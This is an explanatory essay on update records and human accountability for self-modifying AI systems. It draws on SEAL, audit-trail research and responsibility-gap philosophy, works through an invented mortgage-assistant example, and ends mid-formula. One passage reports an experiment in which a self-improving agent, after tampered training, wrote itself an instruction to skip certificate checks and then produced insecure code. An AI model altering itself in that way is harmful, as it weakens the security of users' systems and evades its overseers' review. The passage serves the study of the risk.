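# Update provenance records and human accountability for self-modifying AI

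## What an update record holds and what accountability requires

An update provenance record, or update record, is a stored account of one lasting change to an AI system. It lists the data behind the change, when it took effect, the resulting version, the tests run on that version, and the person or rule that approved the change. Such records matter most for self-modifying AI systems, which make lasting changes to their own prompts, memory, tools or weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds), with or without a person approving each change. If such a system harms someone, the version that caused the harm may be one that no person ever looked at, and the record may be the only evidence of how that version came to exist. It is an open question whether anyone can be held answerable for the harm through the record, or whether it only documents a change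 that nobody understood or controlled.

Most released language models do not change their own weights. A developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it, then leaves the weights unchanged until the next version has been trained and tested (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026). Under continual learning, the weights keep changing while people use the system, so the model in use after six months is no longer the one that evaluators tested. According to the same post, continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models as of January 2026. Other lasting changes are further along. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems built around large models increasingly use experience and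 feedback to alter their prompts, memories, tools and workflows, as well as the models themselves.

### How a released model can change itself

SEAL, a research system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), shows the mechanism on a small scale. The researchers give a model a passage of text and prompt it to list the passage's implications. This list is a *self-edit* (SE), training material the model writes for itself. A script then briefly trains the model on the self-edit through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which changes its weights from θ to θ′. In symbols, the update is θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE). The researchers then ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text again.

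SEAL wraps this inner loop in an outer loop that trains the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five candidate self-edits, and the script trained fresh copies of the model on each. The candidate whose copies answered questions best received the reward, and the model then trained on the 50 winners. After two rounds, the model was better at writing text that raised its own later score, which seems to have meant writing more detailed lists of small, separate facts.

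Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the raw passage. Training on implications it wrote itself raised its score to 39.7% before the outer loop and 47.0% after, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with text from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. When a single training run covered 200 passages, it scored 43.8%. The method also worked when the prompt asked for question-and-answer pairs instead of implications. In a separate experiment on grid puzzles, a smaller model chose its own learning rate and number of training passes along with its data.

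SEAL has weaknesses that matter to anyone who might later have to answer for such a system. Its performance on earlier passages declined as edits accumulated, because new updates can overwrite what older ones taught. The reward covered only the questions supplied with each passage, so it would not detect a change in how cautious the model had become about another subject. A business with a day's worth of customer conversations does not have such questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own, but the same model would then write both the training material and the test.

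An AI system can modify itself without changing its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system specifies how to change itself. The procedure could collect training data, alter how the model behaves when it runs, or rewrite the software around the model. SEAL is the narrow case, in which the self-edit consists only of training data and training settings.

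The difference matters a good deal for records, because a person can read a change to a prompt or a memory. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a self-improving agent, after training tasks that the experimenters had tampered with, added a standing instruction to skip the check that a website's security certificate is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks. That is a bad outcome, but the cause sat in a line of plain text that somebody could have found and deleted. With a weight change, the readable part is the training material, and the change itself is a shift in millions of numbers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative draws the practical contrast: an operator can delete a harmful document from a system's reference files, whereas nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably.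 (Readable is a relative term here. A person who reads a new line in a prompt still has to guess what the model will do with it.)

### The fields of an update record

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, set out in detail what a record should contain at each stage of a model's life. They had in mind models that people update, and the fields carry over to self-updating ones with some strain. Grouped by the question that an investigator would bring, the fields come to roughly this:

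| Part of the record | Contents | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Version identity | The new version and its parent, with instructions, tools, retrieval and runtime settings | What was running? |
| Data | The dataset version, its origin and any processing | What went into the change? |
| Training run | Code version, training settings, a checksum of the resulting model | How did the change come about? |
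| Time and reach | When the version went live, and for which users | When, and for whom? |
| Evidence | Tests, scores and known limits at sign-off | On what evidence did it go live? |
| Approval | The decision's owner, reasons, scope, conditions and any waivers | Who allowed it? |

In their design the entries also form a chain in which later tampering shows.

The first row is harder to fill than it looks because a system can change without any change to its program code. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, points out that a system's behaviour depends on the combination of model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime settings, and that each can change while the code stays the same. A label such as "version 41" can therefore stay the same when the system changes. A digest, a short value calculated from the contents themselves, changes when they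 do. Azarang describes one release pipeline that approved an AI system based on fourteen evidence records, all with an empty identity field, so the records didn't show what had been tested.

According to Azarang, an approval must come from someone entitled to give it, cover what went live, and come in the right order relative to the evidence it rests on. These are formal checks, and Azarang says they do not assess whether the approver thought about the decision or just clicked.

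Ojewale and colleagues want every redeployment to trace back to a documented reason, a fresh evaluation and an explicit approval. A self-modifying system that updates nightly would need 365 approvals a year. If a person gives them, they will probably stop reading what they approve at some point. If a script gives them, the record will list the script as the decision's owner and passing tests as the reason.

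### From records to accountability

Accountability requires more than a complete record, at least on the definition that work on algorithms usually borrows. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, which may be a person or an organisation, and a *forum*, such as a court, regulator, parliament or superior. The actor must give an *account* that explains and justifies its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass *judgement*, and the actor may face *consequences*, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his terms fit a company just as well.

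An update record supplies material for the account but none of the other elements of accountability. Bovens makes the same point about transparency. Publishing information helps a forum that wants to examine it, but does not oblige any particular forum to do so or the actor to justify anything. Update records help most with establishing facts, which is the first part of Olsen's breakdown of accountability that *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites. The other parts are assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the means to sanction it.

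Scholars disagree about the last element. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, while Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is merely volunteering information. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, compare his definition with one by Lindberg, in which the sanction is for failing to inform or justify, and a penalty for the conduct itself is a separate matter. Under Lindberg's definition, a firm that hands over a perfect log and a sincere justification has largely done its duty, but under Bovens's the forum can still penalize the firm for conduct it finds indefensible. Bovens's definition is more useful for asking about harm, because the person harmed usually wants more than a good explanation.

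Accountability is often confused with traceability and explanation. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct which data, versions and decisions led to the system in use at a given time, and a good record provides it. An *explanation* is an account of why the system behaves as it does, good enough to predict or correct that behaviour. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail gives the order of events without showing that one caused another. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, treat traceability and explainability as separate inputs to accountability, and note that a developer can make information available that nobody understands. Kacianka and Pretschner argue that accountability presupposes causality, so if the record does not show the cause, an investigator has to find it elsewhere or proceed without it.

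*Control* is the practical power to prevent, stop or reverse a change in behaviour. Bovens separates it from accountability because control includes orders and rules given beforehand, whereas an actor gives an account afterwards. A person can have either one without the other. For example, an engineer may be able to roll back any update without having to answer to anyone, and a chief executive may have to answer for an update she could not have stopped.

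*Moral responsibility* concerns fair blame, which on most views requires some knowledge and some control. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm calls for someone to answer for it but nobody had either. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or accept a penalty, and it can exist without blame. What Bovens calls the problem of many hands shows why the difference matters. When many officials have contributed to a decision, a forum can hold the organisation to account as a whole without establishing which official did what. Bovens thinks it is fairer to hold individuals to account in proportion to their contributions, but the forum then has to know what those contributions were. So a claim against a company may need little from an update record, perhaps only proof that the company's system gave the advice, while blaming a particular employee needs far more.

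### An invented example: the mortgage assistant

In an invented example, a lender's mortgage assistant updates itself every night. It writes 200 question-and-answer pairs from the day's customer conversations and fine-tunes itself on them, much as in SEAL's inner loop. The updated assistant goes live if it passes a set of automatic tests. These tests serve as its approval gate, a point that no update gets past until a named person or a predefined test accepts it. A manager approved this routine before launch, but nobody approves the individual nightly updates.

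The update of night 41 passes. On day 42 the assistant recommends a mortgage unsuitable for a customer's income, and the customer takes the advice. The complaint arrives months later, after the assistant has updated itself perhaps a hundred more times.

Suppose the lender kept a good record. An investigator can establish that version 41 gave the advice, that it was made by training version 40 on 200 stored pairs, and which conversations those pairs drew on. The record also shows the hour version 41 went live, the tests it passed and its scores, and that the prompt and the table of interest rates had not changed that week. The approval entry lists the test suite, backed by the manager's signature from before launch.

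An update record is worth having. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case, a bank chatbot that people update, and observe that without a trail the bank would have to piece together basic facts from configuration files and email threads. Even with one, they add, the bank must still analyse logs and interview staff to learn why a customer got bad advice. The bank can interview the people who picked the training data, whereas at the invented lender the assistant wrote the 200 pairs itself.

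The investigator would next check whether version 40 would have given the same advice. If the lender kept a working copy, it can put the customer's question to both versions many times, since answers vary. A clear difference would show that the change happened on night 41, but not which pairs caused it. If there were no difference, the investigator would have to search the forty earlier nights and their 8,000 pairs, or the original model. Even if every pair was accurate, the new material might have overwritten some older caution about affordability, as happened to earlier knowledge in SEAL. The tests may also never have included a customer like this one. The record would show that omission to someone who already knew to look for it, but that does not mean anyone could have seen it on night 41.

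The manager approved a routine but never saw version 41. The engineers chose the tests, another company may have supplied the original model, and the lender offered the assistant to customers and earned money from it. Any of them might have to appear before an ombudsman or a court.

So the lender's file leaves two questions open. The first is whether the record lets anyone understand how the update on night 41 changed the assistant, or gave anyone the power to stop it. The second is who is accountable to the customer for the harm, and whether the first question must be answered before that can be decided.

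## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible for a machine that learns

The question of who should answer for a machine that changed after its release is older than language models. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem and made the argument that most later writers start from. His examples were lifts, a Mars rover, a cancer-screening program and a robot dog. Like the lender's mortgage assistant, these systems keep learning in use, so they act partly on rules that no engineer wrote.

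People hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible when it works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible when it does not. The maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. Learning disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that studies the traffic in an office tower to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the wait.

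Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, the specification gives the maker or the operator that knowledge and control.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts by, in response to surroundings that its maker does not control.
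4. The maker therefore cannot predict what it will do, and cannot fully check a neural network that keeps changing.
5. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or stands where no expert is available.
6. So for a growing class of harms nobody has enough knowledge and control, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Since the law can make a company pay without finding it at fault, his argument is strongest about blame.

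### What a complete record changes

Suppose the lender recorded every nightly update to its assistant, including the one on night 41, after which the assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The record doesn't affect the first two steps of the argument, because one is a claim about fairness and the other is about ordinary machines. The third step describes what happened, because the day's customers shaped the assistant, and the record shows which ones.

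The fourth step, that the maker cannot check the machine, is more vulnerable. Matthias gives two reasons for it. The first is that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people can only give it test cases and observe the results. The second is that a machine that learns continuously does not stay the same long enough to be tested properly. A stored copy removes the second problem, because the lender's engineers can test version 41 on ten thousand invented customers without it changing. The first problem remains, as does what the philosopher Hatherley calls update opacity, the inability of users to say why a new version answers the same input differently from the old one.

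Recording updates does not slow them down or give the operator more time to supervise them. An approval gate would, because it holds each update until someone has looked at it, but a lender can keep perfect records without having such a gate.

Part of the record does exist before the harm, since the 200 training pairs and the test scores are on file before version 41 serves its first customer. Anyone who read them would know what went into the update and how it had performed, but not that the assistant was about to give bad advice to somebody on a modest income, unless a test happened to cover that case. That becomes known only months later, through the complaint. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about explainable AI. A few specialists with plenty of time may be able to scrutinise a complex system, but only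 after the fact, which does not mean that anyone involved could have predicted its behaviour. Fair blame depends on what a person knew, or ought to have known, when she acted, so what the complaint later revealed cannot count as something she knew on night 41.

The investigation can give the lender that knowledge for later nights, though. If it finds that training on customer conversations made the assistant less cautious about affordability, the lender knows from then on that its routine can do this. If the same thing happens on night 200, ignorance will be a poor excuse. Matthias would probably disagree. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift, so he thinks such statistical knowledge doesn't help decide who is responsible. I think most people would say it does.

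People blame a driver who speeds past a school even though she doesn't know which child might step out, because she knows the kind of risk she is taking.

### Blame for the decision to release

If knowing the risk is enough to make someone responsible, they can be blamed for an earlier decision. Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He allows that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts of this type if the manual did not warn of the dangers, but he calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

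Later writers focused on what philosophers call *tracing*, which means following responsibility back from a moment when a person lacked control to an earlier moment when they had it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the usual example of a drunk driver. He may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If somebody had drugged his tea, responsibility would trace to that person instead.

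They extend the idea to cases with several people and a machine. An airline pilot normally defers to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, so he has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to. If he skips the check, his responsibility for a later collision can come from that omission. If he did everything expected of him, responsibility may lie with the engineers, inspectors or mechanics he relied on. On this view, designers have a duty to build systems that users can inquire into. An update record seems to be one way to meet that duty.

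Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the same reasoning to unpredictability. They argue that a manager at a car company can legitimately be blamed for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They say the same of a properly trained commander who sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians, but they are less sure about the engineers, who have less power over such decisions.

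At the lender, this reply makes the oldest entry in the file, the manager's approval of the routine before launch, more important than the entry for night 41. It matters whether anyone told her that new training can overwrite old caution, whether she asked for tests on low-income customers, and whether anybody objected. If a memo warned her and she signed anyway, she can be blamed. If she commissioned sensible tests and they found nothing alarming, tracing leads to a person who did nothing wrong, and a smaller version of Matthias's gap remains.

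After three years of nightly self-modification, that one signature covers about 1,100 versions, and the latest may behave very differently from the assistant she saw. It is more plausible that she or her successor should have reviewed the update routine again than that she foresaw what the assistant became. A file showing three years without a review is good evidence that nobody reviewed it.

### Denying the gap, or living with it

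Some philosophers think the search for a culprit is a mistake in the first place. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects an assumption shared by the pessimists who want to halt AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. Either people can trace the harm to a human, in which case that human is responsible and there is no gap, or they cannot. In the latter case, if the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, the demand for a responsible party was ill-founded, so nothing is missing. (Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines.)

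The customer with the unsuitable mortgage might find this cold. Her demand for a culprit is at least a reasonable place to start because, unlike with a lightning strike, people designed the assistant, approved its routine and made money from it. Tigard's dilemma also makes evidence more important, since which half applies depends on whether there is a responsible human to find. A lender without records can claim that nobody was responsible when the truth is only that nobody can tell who was. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept with two, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. A record can do more about the first, which involves missing knowledge, than about the second, which involves missing control.

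Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that society tolerates this if engineers have made failures as rare as is technically feasible and no individual bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this restates the problem, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. They also distrust letting engineers set the threshold, and point out that courts have moved away from relying solely on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical negligence. Self-modification adds another difficulty, because a bridge stays much the same after its inspection, while a tolerance level for the assistant would have to cover versions that do not exist yet. Recording the failure rate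 of each version would at least show when the assistant had exceeded that level.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps because they can relieve people of *tragic choices*, in which two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and any decision leaves a moral stain. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one faces such a choice. She may feel guilty whatever she does, and others may punish her for not choosing as they would have. Handing the decision to a colleague would only move the distress to someone else, whereas a machine would not feel it. Danaher argues that handing the choice to a machine brings this relief only if people do not trace it back to a human afterwards.

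Danaher responds to Di Nucci, who holds that people who delegate to a machine lose none of their responsibility for the result, so hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher grants that people can blame the managers for delegating, but he thinks the decision to delegate may be fully justified even when the choice that follows is painful. He also considers whether his view would give people an excuse for *agency laundering*, in which someone obscures their own part in a harm by routing the decision through another entity. Rubel, Castro and Pham described this practice in 2019, citing as an example Facebook's appeal to the complexity of its advertising algorithm after the platform had facilitated antisemitic advertisements.

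Danaher's argument does little to excuse the lender, because he limits it to tragic choices and to systems that people have reason to think reliable. The lender faced no tragic choice, since no competing duty obliged it to recommend a mortgage the customer could not afford. A hospital triage system fits his argument much better, but even that would have trouble meeting the reliability condition if it retrained itself every night, since people's confidence rests on the version they tested. A long record of passed tests might also make agency laundering easier, by giving managers impressive evidence to cite in their defense.

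### Four gaps, and which of them a record narrows

Most of this argument concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI erodes four kinds of responsibility, and that Matthias addressed only the *culpability gap*, in which nobody is a legitimate target of blame. An update record can expose the engineer who waived a failed test, but it can also give everyone a legitimate excuse, since each person can show that the tests passed and the procedure ran as written. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such an excuse have less reason to prevent the harm.

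The *moral accountability gap* is a loss of people's ability to answer ordinary why-questions about what they do. One example is a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it. An adviser at the lender would be in much the same position. She could truthfully tell the customer that the assistant had trained on 200 question-and-answer pairs the night before. That may be relevant, but it would not explain why the assistant assessed the mortgage as suitable. Some of this gap exists because firms hide how their products work from competitors and customers. A record that outsiders may read would help reduce this concealment.

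Records probably help most with the *public accountability gap*, which concerns the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum, in Bovens's sense. Caseworkers who met citizens used to exercise much of the discretion in public agencies. Software moved that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors who are not accountable to voters. Data now pass through so many organisations that a citizen may not know where an error began. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors for American welfare systems who could not or would not disclose why their systems had failed. If a public housing agency ran the mortgage assistant, a parliamentary committee could answer many of its first questions from the entries for data sources and approvals, unless a contractor owned the record and refused to hand it over.

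Their last category, the *active responsibility gap*, concerns the duty to prevent future harm. Some people who build or use AI sincerely believe that preventing harm is somebody else's job. Others know their duty but lack the training to carry it out, or the nerve to resist pressure from above. Adding an entry to a log does not train anyone to recognise a dangerous update. An engineer who knows her name will appear in the log may be more careful, or she may focus on making the record protect her from blame, and philosophical argument cannot settle which.

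### The two conditions of meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose *meaningful human control* as the remedy for all four gaps. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force but not on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it, starting from Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A machine that people act through can be part of that process, so the definition applies versions of both requirements to the people and the machine together.

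The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. They illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Its answers were right, but it relied on the background, since most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The mortgage assistant might likewise have given good advice for forty nights only because its customers happened to be well off.

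The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold its behaviour against her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that role but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the condition, even though the programmers and commanders together have all the knowledge it requires.

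A log alone meets neither condition. Tracking depends on what the assistant would have recommended if the customer had earned less, but a log records only what it did recommend. Engineers should still test the assistant on altered incomes and store the results, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable. But the next night's update can remove the assistant's responsiveness.

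Tracing requires a person who understands the system, and a log that records her name doesn't show that she does. Suppose the lender's engineers know that nightly training may make the model lose some of what it learned earlier, and they assume that management has accepted this risk. The manager has accepted responsibility for the training without ever understanding its risks. The log could document the engineers and the manager flawlessly even though the manager lacks that understanding, so tracing requires more than traceability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is about more than finding someone to blame after an accident, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent one.

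In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention learning systems that reprogram themselves among those that may be incompatible with meaningful human control. Their worry is about reprogramming that does not demonstrably track the reasons of designers, regulators or users, which leaves room for self-modification within limits that somebody has tested. Nor does the theory require a person to approve each change as it happens, since control in this sense can come from a decision made at some distance in time and space. The manager's single approval could be enough, in principle, if the routine confined what an update could alter and she understood those confines. (Control of this kind doesn't guarantee decent behaviour. A lender that deliberately trained its assistant to push oversized loans would be in control of it, and culpable.)

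### Many hands and the named approver

Requiring one person who understands and accepts responsibility is difficult when many people contribute to an outcome, which is known as the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 for public officials who each contribute to a government's decisions. Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing, and Bovens to complex organisations in general. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the example of an automated car to show how AI increases the number of contributors: a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, other motorists whose driving supplied data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Any of them may have contributed to a crash that none could have foreseen. For the mortgage assistant, the contributors also include the customers whose conversations became its training material, most of whom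 presumably did not know that they were helping to shape its next version.

Naming an approver solves part of the problem of many hands, because the ombudsman then knows whom to call first. But the problem is also that knowledge and control are spread across many people, and they remain so after one person signs.

It may instead create what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the human nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the people who own and control the technology. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving in automated mode with an operator on board when its sensing system failed, and prosecutors later charged the operator. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber and Arizona's authorities seem to share the moral blame, because Uber chose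 to test features on a public road before they were safe, and the authorities allowed it in the hope of attracting technology companies. They do not claim that the operator was blameless, since she could have intervened. A record naming only her would have been accurate but would have omitted Uber and the authorities.

The lender could respond to the complaint by having a compliance officer sign every update before the branches open. She would get 200 training pairs, a page of test scores and twenty minutes. If she refused, customers would get yesterday's version and the sales director would call her. Matthias noticed a similar difficulty with his cancer-screening program. Having an expert verify each diagnosis would solve the responsibility problem, but the program exists for places that have no expert. Similarly, the lender automated its updates because nobody had time to make them by hand.

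It is fair to blame the officer for an update she signed only if she could understand what she was approving, could refuse it, and knew what responsibility she was accepting. Experiments are needed to measure how much reviewers can catch. The record can still show what kind of approval she gave if it includes what she saw, how long she had to review it, how often she had refused updates before, and what happened when she did. Those entries would help protect her from blame if she never had a real chance to object, and would also show whether she had ample opportunity to review the update but failed to do so.

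The record should also name whoever designed the approval gate and decided that twenty minutes was enough. That person had more control over what went live than the officer did, and an ombudsman who starts with the officer's signature needs a way to identify them. A lender has little reason to include this entry voluntarily, since it leads to its own senior managers.

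## Philosophical arguments about whether a recorded change is an understood one

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much of an update the lender's compliance officer could understand from its record, and about how much understanding is needed for accountability.

### The case for records

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that records should explain why a system behaves as it does by connecting what it did with how its makers built it and for what purpose. This is more than traceability in the sense used so far, because it also requires the reasons for the design. At the lender, these would include why it wanted nightly updates and why it trained the mortgage assistant on customer conversations. If the file contained a note that the engineers had dropped affordability cases from the test suite to save time, it would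 explain a good deal about the bad advice on day 42 without anyone having to look inside the model.

Azarang quotes two official definitions of traceability that differ on this point. An international software standard requires only that people can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and a test. A technical report on configuration management defines traceability as how far each element "establishes its reason for existing". The 200 question-and-answer pairs from night 41 easily meet the software standard. Their reason for existing is that the routine required the assistant to write 200 pairs, which is true but doesn't help anyone understand the change.

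Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue for less explanation and a broader record. Their model is English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision, not whether it was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, avoided any appearance of bias, and made the decision herself instead of handing it over entirely to someone else. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. Courts have been able to review even life-and-death decisions, although they can no more observe an official's thinking directly than they can that of an opaque AI system.

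Cobbe and colleagues want organisations that automate decisions to keep records from the commissioning of a system through to any later investigation, a property they call *reviewability*. A reviewer who suspects that a model relied on irrelevant information can then examine the factors its designer selected, the training data and the details entered for a particular case, without understanding how the model works. They argue that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in a careless assumption about its use. For the mortgage assistant, a reviewable file would hold the board minutes, the risk assessment, the contract with the supplier of the original model, and a record of what happened to the customers, none of which would appear in the entry for night 41.

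This approach works best where people made the choices. Almost all the human choices at the lender came before launch, so a reviewer would learn a lot about the routine but little about what happened on any one night. Cobbe and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can use one piece of information as a proxy for another. A list of the factors somebody chose may therefore omit the one that mattered.

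In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI acknowledged that a model's output can't always be explained, and offered traceability as one of the measures to fall back on when it can't. The record then substitutes for an explanation, whereas for Kroll it is supposed to help provide one.

People can easily confuse recording a change with understanding it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) puts the ability to reconstruct decisions and the understanding of a whole system on a single scale, because it holds that both draw on the same organisational competence. Yet one practitioner it quotes feared a "loss of architectural visibility" as AI-generated parts accumulate, including code that appears to work but that nobody can validate. The version history could still list an author and a date for every line of that code. The lender is in much the same position,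 and a single score for both abilities could hide the lack of understanding.

### Seeing a system without knowing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that people can see into a system without knowing how it works or being able to change it. A customer who obtained all 200 training pairs would still be unable to tell which of them mattered or make the lender retrain anything. The compliance officer has more control because she can refuse tonight's update, but she cannot change the routine that produces the updates.

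However, Cobbe and colleagues quote Ananny and Crawford to support their own argument. In the quoted passages, Ananny and Crawford want people to hold systems accountable "by looking across them" instead of inside them, and to understand how the parts, including people, work together. Their criticism therefore applies more to a narrow log of training runs than to a broad record of who decided what.

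A wide record may be impossible for anyone to use. Cobbe and colleagues borrow from Stohl and others the idea of a transparency paradox, in which more visibility leaves people knowing less. An organisation practises *strategic opacity* when it deliberately buries the important page among thousands. If the page is buried only because nobody considered what the reader needed, the result is *inadvertent opacity*. If the lender sent the ombudsman 8,000 training pairs and forty sets of test scores, he might struggle to tell which kind of opacity he was dealing with. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be relevant to the particular forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them. A record with gaps can also do harm by suggesting that the fault lies wherever the record is fullest.

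### Update opacity

Even if the right person has a clear, accurate record of an update, she may not understand the change. Hatherley (2025) gives a reason to think so in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. He imagines a doctor who enters findings *a*, *b* and *c* into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis, *x*. After an update, the doctor enters the same findings for a second patient, who is identical to the first in every relevant respect, and the system returns diagnosis *y*.

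A record can tell the doctor when the update happened and what data went into it, but not which diagnosis to believe. She can't assume the newer one is right, because more training data sometimes makes a model less accurate, overall or for particular groups. She might also wonder whether to call the first patient back.

Hatherley says that *update opacity* occurs when expert humans cannot, on inspection, say why in general the current version of a model gives output *y* for input *x* when a previous version gave *z* for the same input. He treats it as a kind of *inference opacity*, the philosopher Anders Søgaard's term for experts' inability to say why a model gives a particular output for a particular input.

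Søgaard also describes *training opacity*, experts' inability to say how the training data led to the model's parameters. This problem applies most directly to update records, which hold the data and identify the resulting model but don't show how the data produced it. Changing the order of the training examples can substantially change the model, so the lender's engineers might fail to rebuild version 41 if the record stored the 200 pairs without their order. Even if it stored the order and every other setting, they might rebuild the model perfectly and still not know why it gave the advice it did.

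People who work with a system also learn by experience when to rely on it. An update can make that knowledge outdated without anyone noticing, and experiments on human-AI teams have found that performance falls while users readjust. Hatherley thinks update opacity is likely to prolong the readjustment. The mortgage assistant's updates resemble what he calls *continuous updating*, in which monitoring, data collection and retraining repeat constantly, so its users might never finish readjusting. Copies of the same system can also become different. Hatherley's doctor could get different diagnoses on the same day from two hospitals that had each retrained the same system on local patients. If every branch of the lender had its own assistant, each branch would have a different version 41 with its own record.

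One objection is that this holds AI to a double standard. Human experts change their minds without telling their colleagues, and doctors don't always know why the clinical guidelines they follow were revised. Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble among humans too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and poorly explained changes to the rules on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But he thinks unexplained changes are worse in AI, because a small update can alter a system's answers drastically and one system may affect millions of decisions. People can also ask a human expert why her advice has changed.

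That last difference is less clear for a system that talks. A customer could ask the mortgage assistant why its advice had changed, and it would produce an answer, but that answer might not describe the real cause. People also give sincere but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. Hatherley cites research in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models.

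### Comparisons, update cards and compatible updates

Most explanation methods describe only the current version of a model. An applicant might learn from a typical one that the lender would have approved her loan if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000, but not why last week's version would have approved it at £30,000. Hatherley suggests developing *bi-factual explanations*, which compare two things that actually happened. For the lender, this would mean explaining why version 41 recommended the mortgage when version 40 had advised a similar customer against it. Little work has been done so far on producing these explanations. Hatherley expects them only to approximate the real change in the model, and thinks they could make users overconfident or give them more to read than they can absorb.

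He also considers *dynamic model reporting*, in which developers issue an update card after each change, listing new performance figures, shifts in the training data, and changes in the model's known limits and biases. Hatherley doubts that developers could maintain such cards for a system that updated every other day. A script could probably write most of a card, so the labour may be less of an obstacle than he supposes. His other doubt, which is harder to resolve, is that an update card describes the model in general, while a user facing a surprising answer wants to know what changed in the reasoning behind it. Update records contain much the same information and have the same limit.

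*Update compatibility* tries to reduce the number of surprises. Hatherley takes the measure from work by Bansal and others. If *h₁* is the old version and *h₂* the new one, the compatibility score is

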